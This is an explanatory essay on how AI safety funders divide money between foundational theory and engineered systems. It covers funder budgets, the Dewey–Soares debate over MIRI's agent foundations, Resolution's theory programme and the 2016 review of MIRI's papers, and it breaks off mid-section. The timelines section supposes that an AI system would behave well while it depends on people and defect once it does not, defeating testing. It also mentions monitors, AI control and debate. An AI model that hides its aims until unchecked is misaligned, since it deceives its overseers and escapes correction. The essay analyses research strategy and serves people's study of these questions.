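# Dividing research money between theory and engineered systems in AGI and AI safety

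## What is funded, by whom, and by which criteria

Foundations, government agencies and AI companies fund research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its safety. Each must decide how much to spend on open theoretical questions and how much on particular systems, tools and tests. In November 2025, for example, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body for high-risk research, cancelled an £18m award for machine-learning development and moved the money to mathematical tools. ARIA announced the change in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) and gave the sum in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*.

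AGI is AI that can do most of the mental work people can do, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess. Researchers have no agreed test for it. Today's leading systems are built with deep learning. Engineers feed large amounts of data to a network of simple computing units arranged in layers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and researchers can't yet reliably work them out by examining it. Large language models, which produce text and increasingly act as software agents, are the best-known of these systems.

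Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, adds that they should do so reliably and without harmful side effects, including as they become more capable. A funder who worries about alignment can pay engineers to build a monitor for sabotage by an AI agent, or use the same money to pay mathematicians to work out when a trained network will behave in new situations as it did in training.

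### The product and the form of the call

Arguments about how to divide the money often treat two distinctions as one. The first concerns what the research produces. Foundational theory produces a definition, theorem, model or explanation. An engineered system is a working artefact that a grant pays to build: an AI model, an agent, a software tool, a testbed, or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems or methods).

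The other distinction is between open challenges and commissioned projects. An open challenge states a problem and leaves the method to the applicants, whether it pays by grant or by prize. A commissioned project is a grant or contract for a product that the funder has specified, usually with milestones. Either form can fund theory or systems, but people who associate theory with open challenges and systems with commissions can mistake an argument about one distinction for an argument about the other. For example, a foundation frustrated with open-ended mathematics may conclude that it should commission software, when it could also hold an open contest for software.

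The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, has funded both theory and engineered systems. It runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund whose portfolio includes game theory and computational complexity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. AISI has also run a bounty programme for new evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do) and for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists that programme among alternative sources of money. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University chooses questions that interest it and pays outside technical teams to work on them. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* lists its grantees, including a group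 at Berkeley that works on defining which risks from the most advanced AI would be intolerable.

| | Open challenge | Commissioned project |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational theory | Alignment Project grants in game theory and computational complexity | CSET's grant for defining intolerable risk thresholds |
| Engineered system | AISI's bounties for evaluations and agent scaffolding | ARIA's £18m machine-learning award, since cancelled |

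The example of commissioned theory fits least well. CSET set the subject, but it also publishes calls for research ideas, so applicants probably shaped much of the work. Funders can specify a theorem they want proved, but they can rarely say what partial progress on the proof should look like after six months. Systems are easier to specify. As a modest example, CSET gave the Python Software Foundation a grant to improve how people report security incidents in the Python Package Index, the public repository of Python software.

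A good deal of funding also fits neither category. Funders often give general support to an organisation whose people they trust and let them decide the programme. The funder has not opened a problem to all applicants, though the grant may look open because it specifies no product.

Some work straddles theory and systems. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, can produce an explanation or a tool. Open Philanthropy's call covered both "toy models", small networks simple enough to study closely, and activation monitoring, in which a detector reads a model's internal signals to catch harmful behaviour. Toy models mainly aid explanation, while a monitor could be put to use. Benchmarks are artefacts, but their designers must first decide what to measure. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks for interpretability itself, made of tasks that a good method should be able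 to solve, and choosing those tasks requires a view of what a good explanation is. The practical way to classify such a grant is by what the grantee must deliver.

### Calls, grants, prizes and milestone contracts

A call for proposals is an invitation to apply for funding, with a published list of subjects and rules. In a fairly typical call in 2025, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40m over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5m. Applicants first sent 300 words. Staff aimed to reply within two weeks and invite the strong applicants to write a full proposal. A small grant might then need only a budget, a plan and a short video call. Staff aimed to reach a decision in about two months.

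Open Philanthropy's call listed 21 research areas. Eight had a star for special interest, and most of those involved experiments on existing language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Three had a dagger, which meant a high bar, and two of these were the most conceptual items on the list: clarifying the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The theoretical study of why networks generalise as they do had neither mark. Yet Open Philanthropy also wrote in the call that safety techniques for systems far beyond human ability seemed to require fundamental research toward a more principled theory. It said that the list leaned toward subjects its evaluators knew, so the marks are better evidence of what it felt able to judge than of what it thought mattered most.

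The funder of an ordinary grant pays for the work whether or not it succeeds, while the funder of a prize pays only for success and leaves entrants to bear the cost of failure. In an inducement prize, the funder promises in advance to pay whoever first meets a stated criterion. Other contests reward the best entries received by a deadline. A milestone contract falls between a grant and a prize, since the funder pays as the contractor delivers each agreed piece and can stop if the contractor misses one.

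These ways of paying do not correspond exactly to the two forms of call. AISI's Challenge Fund, described in AI Security Institute's *Grants*, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for unresolved questions in AI safety and security and welcomes ideas outside its priority areas. But it pays monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can manage this, but it may be hard for a small non-profit with no reserves.

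### The funders and what they pay for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public digest of grantmakers, its staff usually find grants through their own research instead of through applications. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes its largest AI safety grant to date, $160m for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving and meant to scale up "rigorous alignment research". The grant is nearly as large as the $168m that Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in all of 2024.

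Other recent recommendations include more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on AI control (keeping an AI system in check even if it has aims of its own), and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and builds benchmarks. Coefficient does not divide its published total into theory and systems, and a phrase like "rigorous alignment research" could cover both proofs and experiments.

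Two British public bodies, AISI and ARIA, also fund research, though with far smaller sums. Besides the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, AISI has funded 20 projects on systemic safety, which concerns the risks of using AI in systems such as financial markets and energy grids. According to the *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to produce AI applications with mathematical guarantees of safety in their contexts of use, especially for critical infrastructure.

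Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses on academic research. Most of its AI money goes to beneficial uses and to speeding up progress in capabilities, with a smaller share for AI safety. Its 2025 safety programme was for foundational research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises Jaan Tallinn's giving. Its evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant, then revise their estimates after discussion. Tallinn states in the same form how far he would defer to each evaluator, and software turns the two sets of estimates into proposed grants. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two recommendations totalling $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, which supports theory about how an ideal agent should reason, and $548,000 for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.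 A lot of SFF's money also goes to policy and forecasting groups that neither build systems nor prove theorems, including $2.035m for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used to serve the smallest applicants, often individuals. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. In *Closing the LTFF*, one manager explained that other funders now run large programmes in the same area, that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that the unusual grants that manager liked best had created legal difficulties for the host charity. The managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through a new funding round called Lightcone Commons. The rest will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1m in hand and will typically make grants below $150,000 (*EA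 Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

AI companies pay for outside research too. OpenAI gave $7.5m to the Alignment Project, arguing that some research should matter even if today's dominant methods stop improving. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, has begun making its own grants. The totals below exclude what the companies spend on their own safety teams.

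*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports the share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that went to AI, and the fund's page on its current round gives the 2026 estimate.

| Funder | Latest total | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building, by Coefficient Giving's own count |
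| AI Security Institute | Over £27m as of February 2026 | The Alignment Project only, including partners' money (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology) |
| ARIA | £59m | The whole Safeguarded AI programme, not one year (ARIA) |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m in 2025; about $20m in 2026 | AI safety only; the 2026 figure is an outside estimate (*AI safety funder bulletin*) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33m in 2025; $20m–$40m in 2026 | All causes; about $29m of the 2025 sum was for AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*) |
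| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35m since 2017 | More than 820 grants over the fund's life (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*) |
| OpenAI | $7.5m in 2026 | Its gift to the Alignment Project (Business Today) |

These figures can't be added up to give a total for the field, because some cover a year and others cover a programme or a lifetime. Some also overlap. The Alignment Project's £27m already includes OpenAI's gift, and Schmidt Sciences and ARIA also back the project. Some figures are commitments rather than payments, and about $9.7m of SFF's 2025 recommendations depended on the recipients raising matching money elsewhere.

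The bulletin has the only broad tally, and it describes many of its numbers as best guesses. It puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400m, while Coefficient's own figure is $351m. The two differ in what they include, since the bulletin counted public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. The bulletin estimates $350m in 2026 for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website over the first half of the year. It guesses $250m for the OpenAI Foundation, based on a plan to give away $1bn across all causes. The bulletin's rows add up to roughly $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026, with some double counting. Even allowing for large errors, Coefficient accounts for more than half in both years, so its staff's view of theory and systems has more influence on the split than everyone else's combined.

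Next year's sums are even harder to predict. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all giving, and AI safety's share is unknown. It also depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted in November that Anthropic had since done so. He also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. If he is right, a crash in the value of AI companies would shrink several of these budgets at once.

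### The criteria

Funders rarely publish a formula, but their calls and announcements repeat a few criteria, including importance and tractability. Importance is how much harm solving the problem would prevent. A reliable way to detect a model that hides its aims would score higher than a better filter for rude language. Tractability is how much progress additional money would produce in a given time. Money for computing time lets a team run more experiments this year, while money for a second salary may do little to help a mathematician who is stuck on a proof.

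Neglectedness is how little money and effort a problem already receives. When the LTFF began in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety, and a $50,000 grant was a larger share of the field's funding than it is now. Neglectedness matters only because early money tends to buy the easiest progress and because a neglected project is less likely to find another backer. A funder who scores neglectedness separately from tractability can easily count the ease of progress twice.

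Replaceability is how likely it is that someone else would fund or do the work anyway. AISI tests for this directly by asking Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not otherwise take place, and ARIA's programme thesis has a similar condition. A crowded field can still contain a project that nobody else would fund or do, so funders have to assess replaceability for each grant.

Field-building, as a funding criterion, means judging a grant by whether it brings capable people into a subject, apart from its results. For example, Coefficient's initial $10m to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute is meant to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant could succeed at that even if the institute produced no useful theorem in its first few years. This criterion appeals to anyone defending theory, but it is hard to check because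 the people may take years to show what they can do.

Capability spillover is the degree to which safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, as when a method for getting a model to follow instructions also makes it a more useful product. At least those funders who think AI is advancing too fast count it against a grant.

Applicability is whether a result, if obtained, could be used on the AI systems people actually build. For example, a theorem about a reasoner with unlimited computing time may be correct and deep but not help an engineer secure a language model.

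## Would the result apply to the AI that gets built?

Agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent embedded in the world should reason and decide, is a good case for examining applicability because both sides put their reasons in writing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, began focusing on it in 2013. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained why he doubted the theory would be much use and put rough probabilities on his doubts. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied.

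### What the theory studies

Dewey was judging the core of agent foundations, "highly reliable agent design". Researchers in this area want a complete description of how an AI system should reason and decide in pursuit of a goal, and they leave efficiency for later. The closest thing they have is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and it is also flawed as an ideal. It is defined as separate from the world it reasons about, so it can't represent the possibility that an action will destroy the machine it runs on.

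Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists more realistic models of the world as one of four topics, along with logical uncertainty, decision theory and reasoning about similar agents.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but that would take too long to work out. For example, the definition of pi determines its trillionth digit, but someone who hasn't calculated that digit should put the chance of a 7 at about one in ten. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats such beliefs as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Suppose a reasoner priced "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for every digit of pi. A trader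 could sell it one share per digit forever, gaining 50 cents about nine times in ten and losing 50 cents otherwise, for an average profit of about 40 cents a share.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) calls a reasoner a logical inductor if, roughly, no reasonably fast trading program with limited risk can make unlimited profits from it. The price in the example therefore has to move towards 10 cents. The paper presents an algorithm that meets this criterion and proves that it learns to predict patterns among mathematical claims, often long before it could check them. But the criterion sets no deadline, and a trader may still make a large finite profit, so it doesn't help an engineer who needs good estimates by a certain date.

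Decision theory becomes harder when other parties can predict the agent, as they might if they had a copy of its software. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers the agent a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1m if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Causal decision theory, which compares what each action would cause, recommends taking both because the contents are already fixed. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take both boxes average $11,000, while agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000.

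MIRI's researchers proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent acts as though it were choosing the output of a calculation that a predictor has also run. According to MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, the theory does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, and better than the main alternative in another standard puzzle.

The remaining topic matters for an AI deciding whether to hand over to an improved version of itself. It can't predict everything a more capable successor will do, just as a novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves, so it needs general grounds for trust. Suppose it accepts a successor only after proving that everything the successor proves is true. If both use the same logical system, Löb's theorem rules out such a proof. The AI would have to settle for a successor with a weaker logic, which would have to settle for one with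 a weaker logic still.

### The argument for funding it

Open Philanthropy's staff spent more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for this research. They didn't find the detailed versions persuasive, or even very clear, and Dewey fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
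2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of such a system are likely to leave it with aims that lead to catastrophe.
4. Designers should therefore have the account before they build the system.

The argument doesn't depend on a particular predicted failure. Dewey compared it with the case for basic science, where people such as Maxwell and Turing found important truths by working on gaps in explanation that bothered them. Basic science can also give engineers a language for stating what a system will do in conditions they haven't tested.

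Soares called this a decent summary but changed step 3. He thought that many small-looking mistakes early in a design would make the finished system extremely hard to align. He expected that a careful team would more likely find that its system didn't work, or see that it was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time, than cause a catastrophe. If he is right, the theory would mainly help by sparing that team a late redesign, and it would have to be ready and fit the team's system by the time the team got stuck.

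### Dewey's estimate

Dewey accepted more of the argument than his conclusion suggests. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of it that gave them confidence. But he doubted that highly reliable agent design would provide such a description.

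He put about 25% on the theory being applicable to advanced AI, with a question mark after the number. He put about 20% on the stronger claim that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible, if they had done relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for the other research, and thought decisions should be based on that figure. He thought 1% would be too low, because MIRI's researchers had thought hard about the problem and some were far more optimistic than he was.

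If the theory can only help by being applicable, these figures imply an 80% chance that an applicable theory would help considerably in the absence of other work, and an even chance that the other work would make it superfluous. Dewey's pessimism therefore comes mostly from doubt that the theory would apply. His main evidence was that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms describing an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in one. AIXI was the nearest candidate, but he could report only that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found it inspiring. He suspected that real systems could only approximate the theory's ideals and might lose its useful properties as a result. One can perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its next input as a rough version of AIXI's method of prediction, but an engineer may not be able to tell from that description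 how the network will fail.

Other kinds of software show that a formal theory can be useful without being complete. Programs that run several processes at once often break because two processes change the same data, or because each waits forever for the other. Engineers use temporal logic, which covers only one aspect of a program, to state requirements such as "a process that asks for access will eventually get it", and then check a design against them. But the engineers wrote the program, so they can match each requirement to the code. Nobody can yet match requirements to the contents of a trained network in this way.

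Dewey also pointed out that the theory had few strong advocates among AI researchers, including those who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Part of the reason was surely social, since MIRI stood outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. One commenter on Dewey's post thought most AI researchers hadn't looked at the theory. Another noted that the four technical advisers in the 2016 review all had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and so might share a blind spot. A third replied that one of the four, Paul Christiano, had started out pursuing MIRI's approach.

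Dewey's best answer to the social explanation was that academics at Berkeley had taken up other ideas that MIRI promoted, such as corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. He also gave the best counterexample. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had championed it. This lack of advocates seems to be weak evidence, and it overlaps with the lack of precedent, since researchers may have ignored the theory because they had never seen it applied. Dewey gave it little weight, judging by the small drop from 25% to 20%.

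The fall to 10% depends on a rival approach. Dewey wanted to train AI systems to reason in ways that people had demonstrated or approved, so that a very harmful decision would have to emerge from a series of steps that people endorsed. He also hoped that systems could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with a person before acting. Drawing on Christiano, he argued that a rough idea of what people want is enough for a system to recognise that they would object to being killed or manipulated, and that a system that starts out roughly right will ask when it is unsure. He was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than MIRI's.

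The commenters' main objection was that Christiano's ideas, on which Dewey relied, looked better partly because fewer people had tried to find fault with them. They also worried that a system forbidden to use powerful but opaque techniques might lose to one without that restriction. Christiano replied that some of the difficulties, such as how to rely on what a system has learned, would also arise for MIRI's idealised reasoners. Dewey conceded that learned rules might be harder to align than formal ones in a system much more capable than people, and that parts of MIRI's theory might be necessary.

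The rival approach has at least proved more applicable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its further training. Resolution, the new organisation that Coefficient Giving funded with $160m, calls this today's primary alignment technique. It differs somewhat from Dewey's proposal, since raters can approve of an answer without approving of the reasoning behind it. Its wide use also doesn't show that it will be enough. Resolution's founders complain that most of the AI companies' methods work without giving any principled insight into whether or when they will fail.

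### Soares's reply

Soares used the programming language C to illustrate his claim about small early mistakes. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to store a piece of text as characters followed by a zero, instead of storing its length at the beginning. A program that copies such text without checking its length can write past the memory set aside for it, and attackers have exploited this for decades.

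The example supports the claim that an early design choice can be easy to make and very hard to undo. It is a weaker argument for theory, because programmers already knew about the other format. They didn't foresee that strangers would one day send hostile text to their programs over a network, and more mathematics about strings wouldn't have helped them do so. In deep learning, the early choices concern training data, the structure of the neural network and what the training rewards. To prevent the kind of mistake Soares feared, a theory would have to inform those choices.

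Soares also argued that basic theory has a better record than AIXI suggests. He granted that AIXI had had little influence, partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He preferred the examples of Bayes on probability, Turing on computation and Shannon on information. In an earlier post, *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), he had explained the institute's view that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without any formal understanding of probability, but would have lacked tools they needed to understand modern AI.

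Those examples are sound but limited. Developers train language models to minimise cross-entropy, a quantity from Shannon's information theory that measures how poorly the model predicted the next piece of text. But Dewey was asking about complete descriptions of an AI system, while Soares was defending useful mathematics in general, so information theory supports Soares's point without answering Dewey's objection. Information theory is also a famous success, and a fair estimate of how often such theories prove useful would have to include the formal theories of reasoning that engineers never used. Neither man tried to count those.

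Chess is a harder case for Dewey. In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, an online discussion of MIRI's plans, one participant contrasted Shannon with Edgar Allan Poe, who had argued in the 1830s that a machine couldn't play chess. Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end and choosing the best. No real machine could do this, but programmers built working chess programs by approximating it. The idealised description helped them make those programs stronger rather than safer, though, and the rules of chess are fixed and known. A critic in the same discussion argued that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

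### Timelines and the route to AGI

A good deal of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't resemble the machine learning of his day. Let p be the chance that AGI comes from deep learning, a the chance that the theory applies if it does, and b the chance that the theory applies if it comes some other way. The overall chance of applicability is then

pa + (1 − p)b.

Values of 50% for p, 5% for a and 45% for b would reproduce Dewey's 25% for applicability, though he didn't break it down this way. If p rises to 90% and a and b stay the same, applicability falls to 9%, and his final 10% shrinks in proportion to a little under 4%. The case for a high p has strengthened since 2017, because systems built with deep learning have begun to contribute to mathematical research. A funder who has become more confident that AGI will come from deep learning should therefore rate the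 theory lower than Dewey did, unless theorists have since found a way to apply it to neural networks.

Dewey's 10% was the chance that the theory would help if it reached a high level of maturity. A funder also has to estimate the chance that the theory will mature before advanced AI arrives. If that chance is one in five, 10% becomes 2%, and the lower figure of nearly 4% becomes less than 1%. Even 1% might justify a grant if enough is at stake and the work is cheap, but the case is weaker than at 10%.

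The choice also depends on how quickly AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. If it happens in one jump, designers may get only one attempt, and an approach that starts from first principles looks better. If it happens gradually, they can test each system and correct the next, which favours learning from human feedback. But gradual progress doesn't guarantee useful warnings. A system that depends on people's cooperation has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs them, so engineers could run many tests without finding the fault that mattered.

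### If today's systems don't lead to AGI

Some people doubt that deep learning will produce AGI, and conclude that basic science should come before safety research or that money for safety should wait. They argue that we can learn about AGI from work on current models only if AGI resembles them. They say that if funders had spent a hundred times as much on the rule-based AI of 30 years ago, we might know no more about AGI today. In their view, a small grant made once researchers understand how to build AGI could achieve more than a billionaire's whole fortune would now.

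One such sceptic compares the problem to a fear that something in fundamental physics might suddenly end the universe. A funder with $10bn to prevent this would first have to find out which theory of physics was true, and so would fund the research physicists were already doing. The sceptic argues that the science of the mind has several competing theories and no way yet to choose among them. On this view the precautionary principle doesn't help, because a precaution based on the wrong theory could do nothing or make matters worse.

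The doubters are right that the value of much current safety research depends on AGI resembling current systems, which nobody can guarantee, but that isn't enough to establish their conclusion. Let q be the chance that AGI comes soon from something like current systems. If it does, money held back for later will achieve nothing. If it doesn't, suppose that money spent on current systems was wasted. When q is 10%, spending now is still better if it would achieve more than nine times as much in the first case as later money would in the second. So the doubters also have to show that safety research on current models would achieve little even if AGI did come from them.

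Their argument doesn't directly support agent foundations either. Someone who thinks the nature of intelligence is an open question might prefer neuroscience or cognitive science, and might doubt that a real mind is usefully similar to an ideal agent.

### MIRI's later course

MIRI moved away from the theory, though not because of Dewey's argument about applicability. According to MIRI (2024), its main effort from 2017 to 2020 was a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and policymakers had been more willing to listen than they expected. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers gave dates for AGI, and the median was nine years away.

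The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results within the relevant time. They had lowered their estimate of the chance that the theory would mature. Dewey's 10% estimate was based on the assumption that it would. MIRI had already given up on its engineering programme, so its history is no evidence that building systems would have served it better.

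Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the change. She wrote that research was the institute's greater comparative advantage, and that it should do more empirical work and develop theory that regulators could use. One reader argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever come up with an original approach to alignment, and that conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did with Einstein. This is a good reason not to read too much into a few slow years, but famous breakthroughs don't show how often such efforts fail. Another reader, commenting on the newsletter in which MIRI (2024) announced the team's departure, objected that a pause in AI development only helps if somebody uses the extra time to solve the alignment problem.

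MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1m that year and projected a median budget of $8m for 2026. Most of its research budget was for governance, though it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. In the discussion of the fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion said that many of the Agent Foundations team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, but that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

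For a while the theorists had no secure place to work. Abram Demski, one of them, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month. In 2026 he joined a new team at Resolution with Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that their projects include how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

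Gillen writes that this work, like most AI safety work in his opinion, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing or stopping the race towards it generally deserves higher priority. He lists logical induction, functional decision theory and corrigibility among the tradition's achievements. These are definitions, theorems and concepts, and he doesn't claim that anyone has used any of them to fix a fault in a working AI system. Dewey had said that attempts to do this were the thing most likely to change his mind.

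### Theory aimed at trained models

Most of Resolution's plans concern a different kind of theory, which starts from how developers train networks. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of learning, launched Resolution in June under the name Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108m of the grant is firm and that the other $52m depends on hiring and how much computing the organisation needs.

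One of its main subjects is debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, helps explain why the judge might choose correctly. Suppose one AI reports the result of a calculation with about a million steps and the other says it is wrong. The judge asks both for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If they disagree there, the error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After about 20 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

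Few real-world questions break down so neatly. Even when they do, a proof that honest argument is the winning strategy doesn't show that training will produce AIs that follow it. Resolution's researchers want asymptotic guarantees, proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably small given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to supply them. It plans to prove results under assumptions about training and then make actual training match those assumptions as closely as it can, so its case for debate depends on experiments as well as theorems.

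Resolution also hopes that AI will speed up theoretical work, and cites a recent result in which AI settled a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. But its founders admit that choosing good definitions may be harder than proving theorems, that today's models have less judgement than the best researchers, and that automation may not work in time. Faster proofs would make a theory more likely to mature, but wouldn't make its assumptions true of a real network.

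Timaeus has come closer to real systems, taking its work to models with billions of parameters. It applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as in neural networks. It aims to learn when during training a network acquires a behaviour, and so when a developer could best intervene. Resolution's founders nevertheless say that no theory-focused alignment non-profit, including their own predecessors, has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading companies' models. They hope to do so in the near term by changing post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from its main body of data.

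## Judging whether past work has made progress

Theorists can make progress for years before anyone uses their results, so a funder can't judge their work by applications alone. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, whose research it and other donors had found hard to assess, so it tried having experts read MIRI's papers.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* describes a way to give mathematical claims probabilities that respect the logical links between them, so that two claims that can't both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* deals with learning from patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in pi, when the answers may arrive after very long delays. *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft, and MIRI hadn't yet written up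 the fourth result, logical induction. In *Proof-Producing Reflection*, researchers got software that checks mathematical proofs to reason, within limits, about its own logic.

Open Philanthropy had asked for work by MIRI's newer staff because it wanted to know what future recruits might produce. It had four technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and two of them read each of the four written papers. It also recruited eight outsiders, seven of them professors of computer science. Only Christiano and Dewey assessed logical induction, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential for the time being. Dewey also spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda as a whole, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

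Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the two groups different questions. He asked the outsiders how sound, new and difficult the results were, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning. He asked the advisers whether the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the danger from AI. A reviewer could therefore find a theorem correct and original without believing it mattered for safety.

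Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made rather limited progress. Most reviewers thought the mathematics took some skill but weren't impressed by it. The advisers compared all the work under review with what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and they thought a supervised student would do a good deal better.

*Proof-Producing Reflection* was the exception. Its outside reviewer thought that few computer scientists could have done the work. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) also quotes the reviewer's reservations that the authors hadn't yet tried their method on a problem of interest in its own right and that it might fail on larger problems in ways that were hard to predict.

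The reviewers saw only five of MIRI's results, chosen partly to show what newer staff could do, and most reviewers hadn't seen the one MIRI thought best. The comparison with a graduate student therefore doesn't justify setting the $1.65m MIRI spent in 2015 against a student's stipend.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5m a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because of its doubts about the theory. Its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results, so another donor couldn't have inferred from the grant that the theory had passed its review. Open Philanthropy thought its own assessment might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the problem when hardly anyone else did and few people were qualified to judge the work. It valued MIRI's unusual approach and its ability to interest researchers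 in AI safety, and saw some promise in MIRI's new work on machine learning. It also wanted to give MIRI credit for having explained the alignment problem early, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's staff could see a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5m a year, and chose one that they thought would signal their opinion accurately.

### Could the reviewers tell?

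Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict what the outside reviewers would think of them. Soares gave probabilities but warned that he hadn't thought about them very hard.

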